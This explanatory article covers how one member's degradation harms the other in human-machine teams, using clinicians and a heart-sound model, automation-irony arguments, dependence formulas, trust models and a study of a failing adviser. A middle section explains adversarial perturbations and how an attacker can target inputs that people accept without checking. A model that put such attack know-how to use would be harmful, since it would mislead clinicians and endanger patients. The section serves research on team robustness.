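# Mutual Failure in Human-Machine Teams

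## Teams of people and machines, and how one member's failure reaches the other

A human-machine team consists of at least one person and at least one machine whose tasks depend on each other and serve a common goal. Examples include pilots with an autopilot, plant operators with automatic controllers, and doctors with diagnostic software. People usually build such teams because the members have different strengths. But because the members depend on each other, when one starts to go wrong, the second can too, and the pair may then do worse than the second would have done alone.

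Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, describe a model that screens patients for heart conditions. It works well for months, until a malfunction makes it miss heart murmurs, the whooshing sounds that can point to a faulty valve. Suppose the screen shows no sign of the malfunction. A clinician listens to a patient, hears a faint sound, sees "normal" on the display and dismisses the sound. The clinician's hearing is as good as it was before the malfunction, and without the model the clinician would have referred this patient to a cardiologist.

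A teammate, human or machine, degrades when it loses accuracy, speed or availability from any cause. A mutual failure occurs when one teammate's degradation lowers the other's performance, so that the team does worse than its sound member would have done alone. "Mutual failure" is not a standard technical term. *A Mathematical Theory of Human Machine Teaming* (Trautman, 2017) perhaps gives the nearest general statement of the idea. It starts from the paradox that human-machine teams often produce worse results than either the person or the machine would alone. The sense used here is narrower because the harm must pass from one member to the other. If the machine breaks and the person performs as well as before, there is no mutual failure.

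### What teammates need from each other

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) counts an AI system as a team member if it takes on a role and functions interdependently with the others. The system need not resemble a person, and the report considers human-animal teams a better comparison than all-human teams.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes dependence from interdependence. Dependence exists when someone or something lacks a capacity (knowledge, skill, energy, time) that an activity requires. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that the parties use to manage such gaps in a joint activity. Some dependencies are hard, meaning they must be met for the work to go ahead, while others are soft and only offer a chance to do the work better. In the paper's example, a guide dog supplies navigation for a blind person, but this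 creates a new need because somebody must tell the dog where to go.

The clinician's dependence on the model is soft at first, because doctors can hear murmurs without software and the model only adds some that they would miss. But like the guide dog, the model creates a new need, since someone must now notice when it is wrong.

How far a fault can spread through a team depends on how its members' tasks depend on each other. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, use a scheme from psychology with four forms of task interdependence. In the pooled form, members contribute without interacting. In the sequential form, one member must act before another can. In the reciprocal form, two members go back and forth, and in the intensive form, everybody works together at once. A fault in a pooled team damages the combined result but is unlikely to change how a colleague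 works, whereas in a reciprocal team it has many chances to do so. Hughes and Habli sorted 53 experimental papers on "human-AI teams" and found that the term covered five quite different kinds of team, so they doubt that findings transfer freely between them. This applies to findings about mutual failure too, because a doctor reading a model's advice and a crew sharing an aircraft with a software pilot are exposed to faults in different ways.

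### Cascades and common causes

In a cascading failure, a fault in one part causes a fault in the next, and so on. The National Academies committee describes a study of three-member crews, each including a software agent, that controlled a remotely piloted aircraft. The agent could exchange messages in restricted English, but it did not send information before its teammates needed it. They had to ask for it, which delayed their work on targets. The people gradually adopted the agent's way of working, until coordination broke down across the crew.

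A common-cause failure, in which one outside cause makes several parts fail together, can look like a cascade from outside. Suppose the microphone in a digital stethoscope wears out and muffles the sound. The clinician listens through it and the model analyses the same recording, so both miss the murmur, though neither error caused the other. Their agreement would normally be reassuring, but here it is almost no evidence about the patient. Hiding the model's answer until the clinician has decided might stop a cascade, but it would not prevent this failure, because both still depend on the same microphone.

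Schlicker and colleagues list faulty inputs as one cause of malfunction, along with technical errors, cyberattacks and data drift, in which incoming cases gradually stop resembling the model's training data. Whether such a cause starts a cascade or affects both members at once depends largely on whether the person has a separate source of information.

### The routes a failure takes

One member's failure affects the other most directly when it produces false information that the other acts on. Researchers call it an error of commission when a person follows a machine's wrong recommendation, and an error of omission when the machine gives no alert and the person also overlooks the problem. The missed murmur is an error of omission, and it is hard to catch because the clinician has no alarm to question.

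A person who notices the model making an obvious mistake tends to trust it less, and that trust returns slowly, so a clinician may still be rejecting good advice long after engineers have fixed the fault. Machine errors also affect people's workload, stress and fatigue, according to the review *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020).

Checking the machine also takes attention away from the task, even when the machine is right. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites a study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer aid than without it. The operators were making the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer only added to their work.

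Disuse causes harm more slowly. A person who stops practising a task gets worse at it, and the loss may stay hidden for as long as the machine works. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted access to generative AI improved high-school students' results during practice but lowered their exam scores once the access ended. The students were still learning the subject, so the result is better evidence that skills can fail to form than that they fade. In *Chest auscultation*, an essay rather than a measurement study, Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026) raise the same worry about AI stethoscopes and doctors' skill at listening to the chest. They think doctors can counter the tendency by comparing the machine's output with what they hear themselves.

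A person's mistakes can also make the machine fail. Many models learn from records that people make. If the clinician, swayed by the model, records a patient with a murmur as "normal", and engineers later retrain the model on those records, the new version learns the mistake as a correct answer. The clinician can also affect the model's work immediately, since placing the stethoscope in the wrong spot gives the model a poor recording to analyse.

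Blocking only one of these routes can make failure through another more likely. A warning that the model may be unreliable should make the clinician less likely to act on a false "normal", but it may also lead the clinician to reject good advice, or to spend so long checking that the next patient gets less attention.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the machine will help when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the machine's output, which researchers measure by counting how often people do it. According to the review *Trust in automation* (2004), trust guides reliance when complexity or an unexpected situation makes it impractical to understand the machine fully. But one can occur without the other. For example, a clinician at the end of a long shift may follow a model without trusting it because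 they don't have the ten minutes needed to check its output.

Over-reliance means following the machine when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. One group of people can do both. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer with cited sources from CORA, a system built on a large language model, and could revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. They took CORA's advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right and it was wrong. Under-reliance and over-reliance therefore each occurred in just over a third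 of the cases where they were possible.

The cited sources made a large difference. When CORA gave a wrong answer, physicians who had been right kept their own answer in 92% of cases if they judged that no source supported CORA's, and in 34.8% if they judged that at least one did. This comparison is based on 48 decisions and on the physicians' own ratings of the sources. A physician already partly persuaded by CORA's answer may have rated its sources more favorably.

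Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, is one explanation of over-reliance and should not be used as a synonym for it. A person may also follow bad advice because they doubt their own ability, or because the advice came first and influenced how they judged everything after it. Chanda and colleagues argue that under pure automation bias their physicians would hardly ever have resisted a wrong answer, but the physicians did so more often.

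### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, writing about process plants with some examples from the flight deck, gave the classic account of why the person is so often poorly placed to step in when the machine fails. In her account, the designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, including taking over when something abnormal happens.

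Operators need skill to take over from automation, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. Bainbridge argues that after a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. When an operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the plant and the usual actions will not work. The operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation tends to make them less skilled and busier.

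Operators' knowledge also fades, including their knowledge of what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

The operator also cannot simply watch more carefully. Bainbridge points to vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than a person can, the person has no good way to tell which of its decisions to accept.

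Two more of Bainbridge's points apply directly to the murmur case. Bainbridge warned engineers who admired the gradual decline of human performance under strain not to copy it in computers, because it is hard to spot: "automatic systems should fail obviously". Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand and relied on that experience, which their successors would not have. A well-automated plant that rarely needs its operators may therefore need to spend the most on training them.

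*Ironies of Automation* argues from other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) applies its argument to office workers who used to write text and now check what generative AI produces. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends it to software agents that carry out whole tasks, and repeats the worry that successors who delegate from the start may never acquire the expertise that oversight requires.

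### Faults that somebody chooses

So far the model has gone wrong by accident. It can also go wrong because an attacker wants it to, and one form of attack works on the learned component, the part of a machine whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data and not from written rules. Write f for the model, x for an input and y for the correct answer, and suppose that the model gets x right, so that f(x) = y. An adversarial perturbation is a change d, no larger than a set bound ε, for which the output on the altered input is wrong:

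f(x + d) ≠ y, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The bars stand for some measure of the size of the change. For a heart recording, x is a long list of sound values, and the bound might limit the change in each value to a thousandth of the full range.

A random fault, such as electrical hiss, also adds some d to the input, but an attacker searches for a d that exploits the model's weak spots. If only one in a million of the permitted changes would turn "murmur" into "normal", hiss will almost never produce one, while an attacker needs to find one only once. Good results under random noise are therefore weak evidence that the model will withstand an attack.

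The small size of the change matters to the team as much as its effect. An engineer can limit the change so tightly that the clinician hears no difference in the recording. Whether the team fails then depends on whether the clinician trusts the model's false answer or what they hear in the recording, which is still reliable evidence. An attacker may also be able to choose the patient and the moment, so experience of the model's ordinary mistakes is a poor guide to these failures.

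### Two yardsticks

Judging that a team did badly requires a comparison, either with the unaided baseline, which is how well the person does the same task without the machine, or with the machine working alone. Schlicker and colleagues propose that human oversight may count as successful if the team either outperforms the machine or does at least as well as the unaided person. A team can meet one of these criteria and fail the other.

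Suppose that, out of 100 patients with murmurs, a clinician alone detects 80 and a model that is working properly detects 90. If the clinician gives way in half of their disagreements, regardless of which is right, the team detects 85, midway between the two. If the model then degrades until it detects only 50, and the clinician gives way as often as before, the team detects 65. That is 15 more than the model alone but 15 fewer than the clinician alone. The team can do better than both members only if the clinician gives way more often when the model is right than when it is wrong.

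Real teams can do worse than the machine alone or worse than the people alone. CORA's own answers were right on 87.5% of the questions that three physicians had rated, based on Chanda and colleagues' figures for answers with and without a supporting source. The physicians' final accuracy, over a slightly larger set of decisions, was 82.6%, well above their unaided score and apparently below the machine's. In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, by contrast, physicians advised by a failing model did better than the model but worse than physicians had done before seeing its advice. Falling short of the machine seems to be common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis, as *Managing the Human Fallback* summarises it, found that combinations of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two, especially when the AI is the stronger.

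Trautman would require a team to do no worse than either member alone, however unreliable the other becomes. For identifying a mutual failure, the relevant comparison is with the member that is still sound, which is the unaided person if the machine has degraded and the machine if the person has. The CORA result is a missed opportunity rather than a mutual failure, because neither member had degraded.

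Bainbridge's argument implies that the unaided baseline can also mislead, because it can fall over time. If clinicians lose the ability to hear murmurs because they have relied on a model for years, their unaided score drops, and a team with a failing model can still beat it. To detect the loss, evaluators would need a baseline from before the model was introduced or from similar clinicians who never used it.

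## Mathematical models and simulations of dependence

Suppose two people check the same valve, and each misses a wrong setting 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it in 1% of 1% of cases, or 1 in 10,000, so the second check reduces missed errors a hundredfold. But the second person may check less carefully after seeing the first person's signature, or both may read the same faulty gauge. Both will then miss a wrong setting far more often than 1 time in 10,000.

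Swain and Guttmann (1983), in *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, gave engineers a way to account for dependence between tasks. Their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), has five levels of dependence between one task and the next. An analyst picks a level by judging how closely the tasks are related in function, place and time. Each level converts the probability that a second checker would fail independently into the probability that the second checker fails when the first already has.

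| Level of dependence | Second checker's failure probability after the first fails | With N = 1% | Both fail, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% | 15 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50.5% | 50.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

At high dependence, a joint failure is about 50 times as likely as under independence, so the second check only halves the number of missed settings. Training the second checker hardly helps, because nearly all of the probability in the "high" row comes from the dependence. If N falls from 1% to 0.1%, that probability falls only from 50.5% to 50.05%.

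The three middle levels are weighted averages of N and 1, in which the 1 has a weight of 1/20, 1/7 or 1/2. According to Yang and Park's *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (2026), these weights never had a documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park made a first attempt to measure them from the errors of student operators who raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. The weight is (c − N)/(1 − N), where c is the share of students who failed the second action among those who had failed the first.

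For one pair of actions, five of 15 students failed the first, and one of those five also failed the second. With N set at 0.1%, a standard value from another method, the weight is about 20%. The weights for the eight pairs that Yang and Park list range from 20% to 100%. But the two estimates of 100% come from one student in one pair and two in the other, and every listed pair had at least one student who failed both actions, which probably makes dependence look stronger than it usually is. Dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the display, which would matter for design if more data confirmed it.

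These equations describe successive human actions. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC (2021), defines dependency as the effect of one human action's success or failure on later ones. Treating a machine as the first checker is a natural analogy, in which the heart model's false "normal" is the first failure and the clinician's dismissal of the murmur is the second. Herberger and Boring contrast THERP's five levels with the full range of dependence in probability theory, which includes negative dependence, where one error makes the next less likely. A clinician who has just seen the model make an absurd mistake may listen to the next patient with unusual care, and none of THERP's levels can represent that.

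A correlation can. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, write the probability that a person and a machine are both wrong as

P(both wrong) = e_H·e_M + ρ·√(e_H(1 − e_H)·e_M(1 − e_M)),

where e_H and e_M are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When the two err equally often, ρ does exactly the same job as the THERP weight, so "high" dependence is a correlation of 0.5.

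Correlated errors also limit how much a team can correct, because a person who agrees with the machine has no reason to look again. If two members are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases and they disagree in 32%. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 12% and they disagree in only 16%. Guo and colleagues argue that above some threshold correlation, no rule for combining the members' answers and stated confidence can beat the better member. Their predictions of team accuracy correlated at 0.94 with the observed accuracy of pairs of people and image classifiers. The threshold is harder to use, because their simple formula for it holds only for members not much better than guessing. For two members who are each right 80% of the time, it gives 3.2, although no correlation can exceed 1. The threshold result also does not cover teams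 that discuss a case and reach an answer neither member had at first.

### A formula for team accuracy

In many teams the person sees the machine's answer and either adopts it or decides alone. Let r be reliance, the share of cases in which the person adopts the machine's answer. Let a be the machine's accuracy and h the person's unaided accuracy. In a share r of cases the team is right with probability a, and in the remaining 1 − r it is right with probability h, so team accuracy is

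T = r·a + (1 − r)·h.

This holds only under strong assumptions. Every answer must be either right or wrong. The person's choice to follow the machine must be unrelated to whether the machine is right in that case or whether the person would be right unaided. A person who rejects the machine's answer must judge as well as if they had never seen it.

Suppose a person working alone is right 80% of the time (h = 0.80) and follows the machine in 80% of cases (r = 0.8). If the machine is right 95% of the time, the team's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.92. If the machine's accuracy falls to 50% and the person keeps following it as often, the team's accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.56. This is a mutual failure because the person alone would still have been right 80% of the time.

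Subtracting h from both sides gives T − h = r(a − h). The team therefore does worse than the unaided person exactly when the machine does, and the reliance rate r is the fraction of the machine's shortfall that carries over to the team. In this example, the machine scores 30 points below the person, and the team loses 80% of that, or 24 points. To keep the loss under 5 points, the person would have to follow the machine in fewer than one case in six.

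If people rely less on a machine when it is less accurate, the team's performance will fall less. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) estimated how much reliance changes with accuracy, as the first step in a simulation of nurses using AI advice. It fitted a straight line to nine measurements from three experiments, in which 3,502 crowdworkers used a model's help to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again. Reliance rose by only about 2 points for every 10 points of extra model accuracy. With that slope, reliance in the example above would drop from 80% to 71%, and the team would score 0.587 instead of 0.56. However, the experiments compared people using better models with people using worse ones, so the slope may not apply when a model someone already uses gets worse. Experiments with advisers that become unreliable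 test that case directly.

Tajima then added assumed effects of experience and task difficulty, and looked for the AI accuracy needed to keep nurses' errors below a target. The main version counts an error only when a nurse follows wrong advice, which assumes that nurses who reject advice are always right. For novices on difficult tasks, the predicted error rate was 41% at 50% AI accuracy, 26% at 70% and 9% at 90%. Keeping errors below 10% required an accuracy of at least 89% for this group and 81% for experienced nurses on easy tasks. Reliance rose so slowly with accuracy that every gain in accuracy reduced errors. The simulation therefore does not support the worry that a moderately accurate machine is the most dangerous kind because people trust it too much.

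A second version allows for nurses' own mistakes and uses the team-accuracy formula in terms of errors:

team error = r(1 − a) + (1 − r)(1 − h).

Even a perfect AI cannot prevent the errors people make when they decide for themselves. Experienced nurses often do this on easy tasks, and with a perfect AI the team's error rate was still 8.6% if the nurses' own accuracy was 80%. When their own accuracy was 70% or below, no AI could bring the team's error rate under 10%. Novices on difficult tasks nearly always follow the AI, so their own accuracy made little difference.

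No nurses took part in this work. Tajima chose the effects of experience and difficulty on theoretical grounds and calls the thresholds illustrative, though varying the assumed effects widely did not change which groups needed the most accurate AI. A more serious problem is that the experiments recorded how often people agreed with the model, which overstates reliance as the formula defines it. In one experiment, people agreed 64% of the time with a model that was right half the time. On a yes-or-no question, a person who ignored such a model would still agree with it about half the time, so following it in 28% of cases would be enough to produce 64% agreement.

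### Where the errors fall

The formula uses one average for reliance and one for accuracy, but a person may follow the machine without question in some cases and doubt it in others. Let r_i be the probability that the person follows the machine in case i, and a_i the probability that the machine is right in that case. Averaging over cases then adds a term:

T = r·a + (1 − r)·h + Cov(r, a).

Here r and a are averages, and the covariance is the average of (r_i − r)(a_i − a). It is positive when people follow the machine mostly where it is right, and negative when they follow it mostly where it is wrong.

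Suppose a person with an unaided accuracy of 0.8 judges 100 cases with the help of a machine that makes 10 errors. The person always follows the machine in 50 of the cases and follows it 60% of the time in the other 50.

| Where the 10 errors fall | Right answers where the person always follows | Right answers where the person has doubts | Team total | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five in each half | 45 | 43 | 88 | 0 |
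| All where the person always follows | 40 | 46 | 86 | −0.02 |
| All where the person has doubts | 50 | 40 | 90 | +0.02 |

In the first row, the machine is right in 45 of the 50 doubtful cases. The person adopts the machine's answer in 60% of the doubtful cases, which gives 27 right answers, and decides the other 40% alone, which gives another 16.

The machine's accuracy is 90% in every row, so testing the machine alone would not distinguish them. A random fault such as electrical hiss is no more likely to occur where people are least watchful, so the covariance between machine errors and human watchfulness should be near zero on average. An attacker can make this covariance negative if they can choose which inputs to alter and know which outputs people accept without checking. The attacker then does more harm than the random fault would with the same number of machine errors.

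The gap between the best and worst rows is only four cases in 100, because even the doubtful person follows the machine in most cases. The gap grows as reliance becomes more uneven. If the person always followed the machine in one half and never in the other, the total would range from 80 to 90.

A negative covariance can also arise by accident, without an attacker. Suppose a heart model was trained mostly on older patients and does badly on young adults, while clinicians seldom question a "normal" result for a young adult because heart disease is rare at that age. The model is then more likely to be wrong about the patients whose results clinicians are less likely to question.

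The person's own accuracy also varies from case to case, which adds another term, −Cov(r, h). This term is positive when people rely on the machine mainly where their own judgement is weak. That is a sensible way to use a machine, but it also means that people follow it most in the cases where they are least able to see that it is wrong.

### How trust changes with experience

Reliance was fixed in advance in these examples, but people revise their opinion of a machine as they see it succeed and fail. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe the process with a Beta distribution, a standard way of expressing uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, which work like running totals of good and bad experience, and the predicted level of trust is its average:

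trust = α/(α + β).

Each success adds a fixed amount to α and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. Both amounts differ from person to person, and for most people a failure adds more than a success does.

A person who starts with α = 60 and β = 40 has a trust of 0.60. With the amounts from one of Guo and Yang's illustrations, a success adds 20 to α and a failure adds 50 to β. One success would raise trust to 80/120, or 0.67, while one failure would lower it to 60/150, or 0.40. After that failure, the person would need four successes in a row to get back above 0.60.

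If the machine is right in a constant share p of cases, trust eventually settles at 20p/(20p + 50(1 − p)). For a machine that is right 90% of the time, this is 0.78, so a person who weights failures this heavily ends up trusting the machine less than its accuracy justifies.

The totals also make trust slower to change as experience accumulates. Suppose one person has seen the machine succeed ten times out of ten, which brings trust to 0.87. Another has seen 190 successes and 10 failures and has almost the same trust, 0.88. The machine then degrades until it is right only half the time. On average, the first person's trust drops below 0.60 after about eight more tasks, while the second person's takes about 111. If people behaved this way, a long good record would make a machine's later failure more dangerous, because its most experienced users would be the slowest to react. Guo and Yang assume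 that the machine's reliability stays constant, so their model was not built for this situation. A person who suspects that something has broken may well disregard the old record and start again.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. The drones gave danger alerts that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and the participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang predicted each person's trust from the drones' successes and failures, the other 38 people's data, and that person's first ten reports and every tenth one after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The error rose to 0.085 when they used only every 25th report.

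The model did not fit everyone. Some people's trust rose and fell in ways that the drones' record did not explain, and four people reported almost no trust throughout. Whether a drone failed or worked well would have made little difference to those four.

The model also requires people to learn immediately whether the machine was right, as the drone operators did. But a clinician who dismisses a murmur because the display reads "normal" may hear nothing more about the patient for years, and may meanwhile count the case as a success, so that the error increases trust in the machine.

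Trust in a robot can also pass from one person to another. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams with several people and robots, so that a person who has never seen a robot fail can lose trust in it after hearing that a colleague trusts it less. This could protect a team by spreading a warning, but it could also spread one person's mistaken distrust to everyone. The extension assumes that people report their trust honestly.

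A model that predicts trust well does not necessarily predict what people do. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) adapted the Beta model for an attack on quiz teams. The adapted model was less accurate than a neural network fitted to the players' behaviour at predicting how much influence players gave each teammate.

### Simulated attacks on a team that can lose trust

Research on adversarial perturbations has mostly left out the person who receives the machine's output. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found keywords related to people in the titles or abstracts of 5,719. They then compared the abstracts with descriptions of six human-related topics and checked the candidates by hand. Nine papers, about 0.1% of the full list, dealt meaningfully with those topics. The automatic filter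 may have missed relevant papers, but it would have had to miss hundreds to change this conclusion.

Fan and colleagues argue that the omission matters because an attack on a team can make later attacks less effective. The attack makes the machine err, and the person notices and stops relying on the machine. Further attacks then change the machine's output but not the decision.

In one simulation, a person and a machine work through ten tasks. The person has a reliance score and adopts the machine's answer when the score is at least 0.7. Otherwise, the person decides alone. After each task, the new score is 80% of the old score plus 20% of a rating of the machine's performance on that task. In one version, the machine is rated 0.3 on an attacked task. A person who starts at 0.80 then drops to 0.70 after one attack, which is just high enough to keep following the machine, and stops following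 it after a second attack lowers the score to 0.62.

When Fan and colleagues varied the number of attacks from none to ten, harm was greatest with a small number of attacks and then levelled off or declined. In an automated system with no person to lose trust, each extra successful attack would have added another wrong decision. Harm was greater when the simulated person was less accurate or had a lower threshold for relying on the machine, and the person's accuracy mattered more than the machine's.

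Fan and colleagues built into the simulation the assumption, based on earlier studies of people, that visible errors reduce reliance. The simulation shows how this affects the number of attacks, but the result depends on some generous assumptions about the person. The attack never deceives the person directly, and in the main simulation the person is right 90% of the time and the machine only 80%, so someone who abandons the machine does better than before. If the machine were right 95% of the time and the person 80%, lost trust would itself be harmful. Expected accuracy would be 15 percentage points lower on each task the person did alone, even if the attacker had stopped and the machine was working normally again.

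The limit also depends on the person noticing that something is wrong. An attack that makes the heart model miss a faint murmur gives the clinician nothing to notice, so their trust doesn't change and the next attack is as effective as the first. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for updating reliance is much simpler than real behaviour, and they did not fit it to data on people under attack.

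### Should a team ever do worse than its better member?

Trautman's requirement that a team do no worse than either member alone would rule out mutual failure. Trautman argues that existing designs don't meet this requirement even when both members are working well.

Many shared-control systems blend the two members' commands:

team action = K_h × (person's command) + K_R × (machine's command),

where the weights K_h and K_R add up to 1. Imagine a powered wheelchair heading towards a pillar. The user steers left around it and the software steers right. Either would be safe, but with equal weights the chair drives straight into the pillar. Trautman proved that blending can break the requirement whenever the likely paths fall into separate groups like this, with a bad option in between. Switching control, in which one member has full command at any moment, is the special case where each weight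 is 0 or 1. It avoids the pillar, but it throws away whatever the other member knows.

Trautman instead proposes estimating the paths of the person, the machine and everyone around them together, and having the machine carry out its part of the most probable combination. In a thought experiment, a robot and its operator approach a crowd waiting for a lift. The robot's sensor data favour passing on the right. The bell rings, and the operator steers left, knowing that the crowd is about to move. A blended system partly or wholly discards that steering. The joint system treats it as evidence about where the crowd will go, and the robot changes its plan.

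The difficulty is that meeting the requirement seems to depend on knowing which member has failed. A person who knows this can easily obtain the guarantee. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) points out that someone who knows whether the human or the machine is better in each category of case, and delegates accordingly, can never do worse than either alone. But the person lacks this knowledge when the machine has just degraded without any visible sign.

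Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved how much depends on that knowledge. They consider yes-or-no decisions by members who give calibrated probabilities, meaning, for example, that 90% of the cases a member rates as 90% likely to be positive turn out to be positive. They look for a fixed rule that turns the members' probabilities into a decision and never does worse than the *less* accurate member. This is a much weaker requirement than Trautman's, but the only rules that meet it always defer to the same member, except where another member is completely certain.

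A small example with 15 patients shows how sensible rules go wrong.

| Patients | Clinician's probability of a murmur | Model's probability of a murmur | Patients who have a murmur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 1 |

Both members are calibrated. Each says 90% for ten patients, nine of whom have a murmur, and 20% for five, one of whom does. Treating anything above 50% as a murmur, each member alone classifies 13 of the 15 patients correctly. If the team sides with whoever is more confident, it gets only 12 right, because in both disagreements the more confident member says 90% and is wrong. Averaging the two probabilities gives 55% in the disagreements and the same 12 correct answers. A team that knew to believe the lower figure whenever the members disagreed would get 14 right, but it could learn to do so only from records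 of how the two have behaved together, not from either member's own probabilities.

The exception for certainty suggests a workable division of labour, in which one member decides and the other steps in only to overrule obvious mistakes. This arrangement is less useful against a fault or an attack, because a degraded model loses its calibration and can assign complete certainty to a wrong answer.

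This theorem does not refute Trautman's joint model, because it concerns fixed rules for yes-or-no answers and assumes no knowledge of how the members behave together. The joint model includes that knowledge, but the knowledge normally comes from data recorded while both members were working, and a new kind of fault can make those data misleading. The requirement is a sensible standard for judging a team afterwards. Guaranteeing that a team will meet it under faults nobody has yet seen would require a reliable way to detect which member has failed, which the mathematics does not provide.

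### What the models leave open

A correct formula may not reveal why a real team did badly. Suppose a hospital finds that its team is right 56% of the time when the machine's accuracy has fallen to 50%. This could happen if clinicians with an unaided accuracy of 80% follow the machine in 80% of cases, or if they follow it in only half of cases but their own accuracy has slipped to 62%. Clinicians in the first situation need help noticing when the machine is wrong, while those in the second need practice. The hospital can tell the two situations apart only by measuring the clinicians' unaided accuracy.

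The formula also treats h as fixed, although a failing machine may lower it. A clinician who rejects the model's "normal" has still seen it, and may listen less attentively or settle for a milder diagnosis than they would have reached alone. If this reduced their accuracy on rejected cases from 80% to 70%, the team in the first example would score 0.54 instead of 0.56. The effect is small because the clinician rejects few answers. If the clinician followed the machine only 20% of the time, the same reduction in accuracy would lower the team's score by 0.08.

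None of these models can predict how often machines degrade unnoticed or how quickly people under real pressure change their minds about a machine. Both are inputs to the calculations, and in the work described here their values come from crowdworkers, students, volunteers in a drone simulator or the modellers' own assumptions.

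## Experiments in which an AI adviser becomes unreliable

An experimenter can decide exactly when a machine gets worse and measure what people would have done without it, but a hospital that discovers a faulty model can rarely reconstruct either. Schlicker and colleagues controlled both in their heart-sound experiment, probably the closest laboratory counterpart to a clinician dismissing a murmur because the screen shows "normal".

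### A heart-sound adviser that fails in steps

Schlicker and colleagues recruited 48 German-speaking participants: 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds through headphones, looked at two visual displays of each sound, and classified it as normal or abnormal. The instructions described an AI system that had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers edited its recommendations by hand so that nine of the first ten were correct, then six of the next ten, then five, and none of the last ten.

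Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the recording and rate their confidence first, and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. This second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. The researchers could also score the first answers separately, which gave them a baseline for unaided performance.

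Across both groups, accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block of ten recordings to 58% in the last, while unaided accuracy did not decline significantly. In the first block, participants using the AI did worse than it would have done alone. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than the unaided baseline, so mutual failure occurred from the second block onwards.

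The team-accuracy formula, T = r·a + (1 − r)·h, gives a rough estimate of reliance from these figures. The team's accuracy fell by 23 points when the machine's accuracy a fell by 90. If reliance r and unaided accuracy h stayed constant, r was about 0.26, so participants adopted the AI's answer in only about a quarter of cases. The same calculation implies an unaided accuracy of about 78.5%, so the advice raised accuracy by 3 points when it was right 90% of the time and lowered it by 20 points when it was always wrong.

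The estimate is more precise for the last block than for the first. When the AI is always wrong, every correct answer must come from a participant who ignored it, so T = (1 − r)·h. If unaided accuracy is between 75% and 80%, reliance is between 22% and 27%. In the first block, the same range of unaided accuracy gives reliance anywhere from 15% to 43%. The averages therefore don't show whether participants relied less on the AI as it got worse. They may have halved their reliance, close to the fall Tajima's slope predicts, or not reduced it at all.

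Cognitive forcing did not help. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but in the last block the forcing group scored 52%, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The AI was wrong every time in that block, so it disagreed with a participant's first answer exactly when that answer was correct. If 78.5% of the forcing group's first answers were correct, participants abandoned about a third of those after seeing the AI's recommendation.

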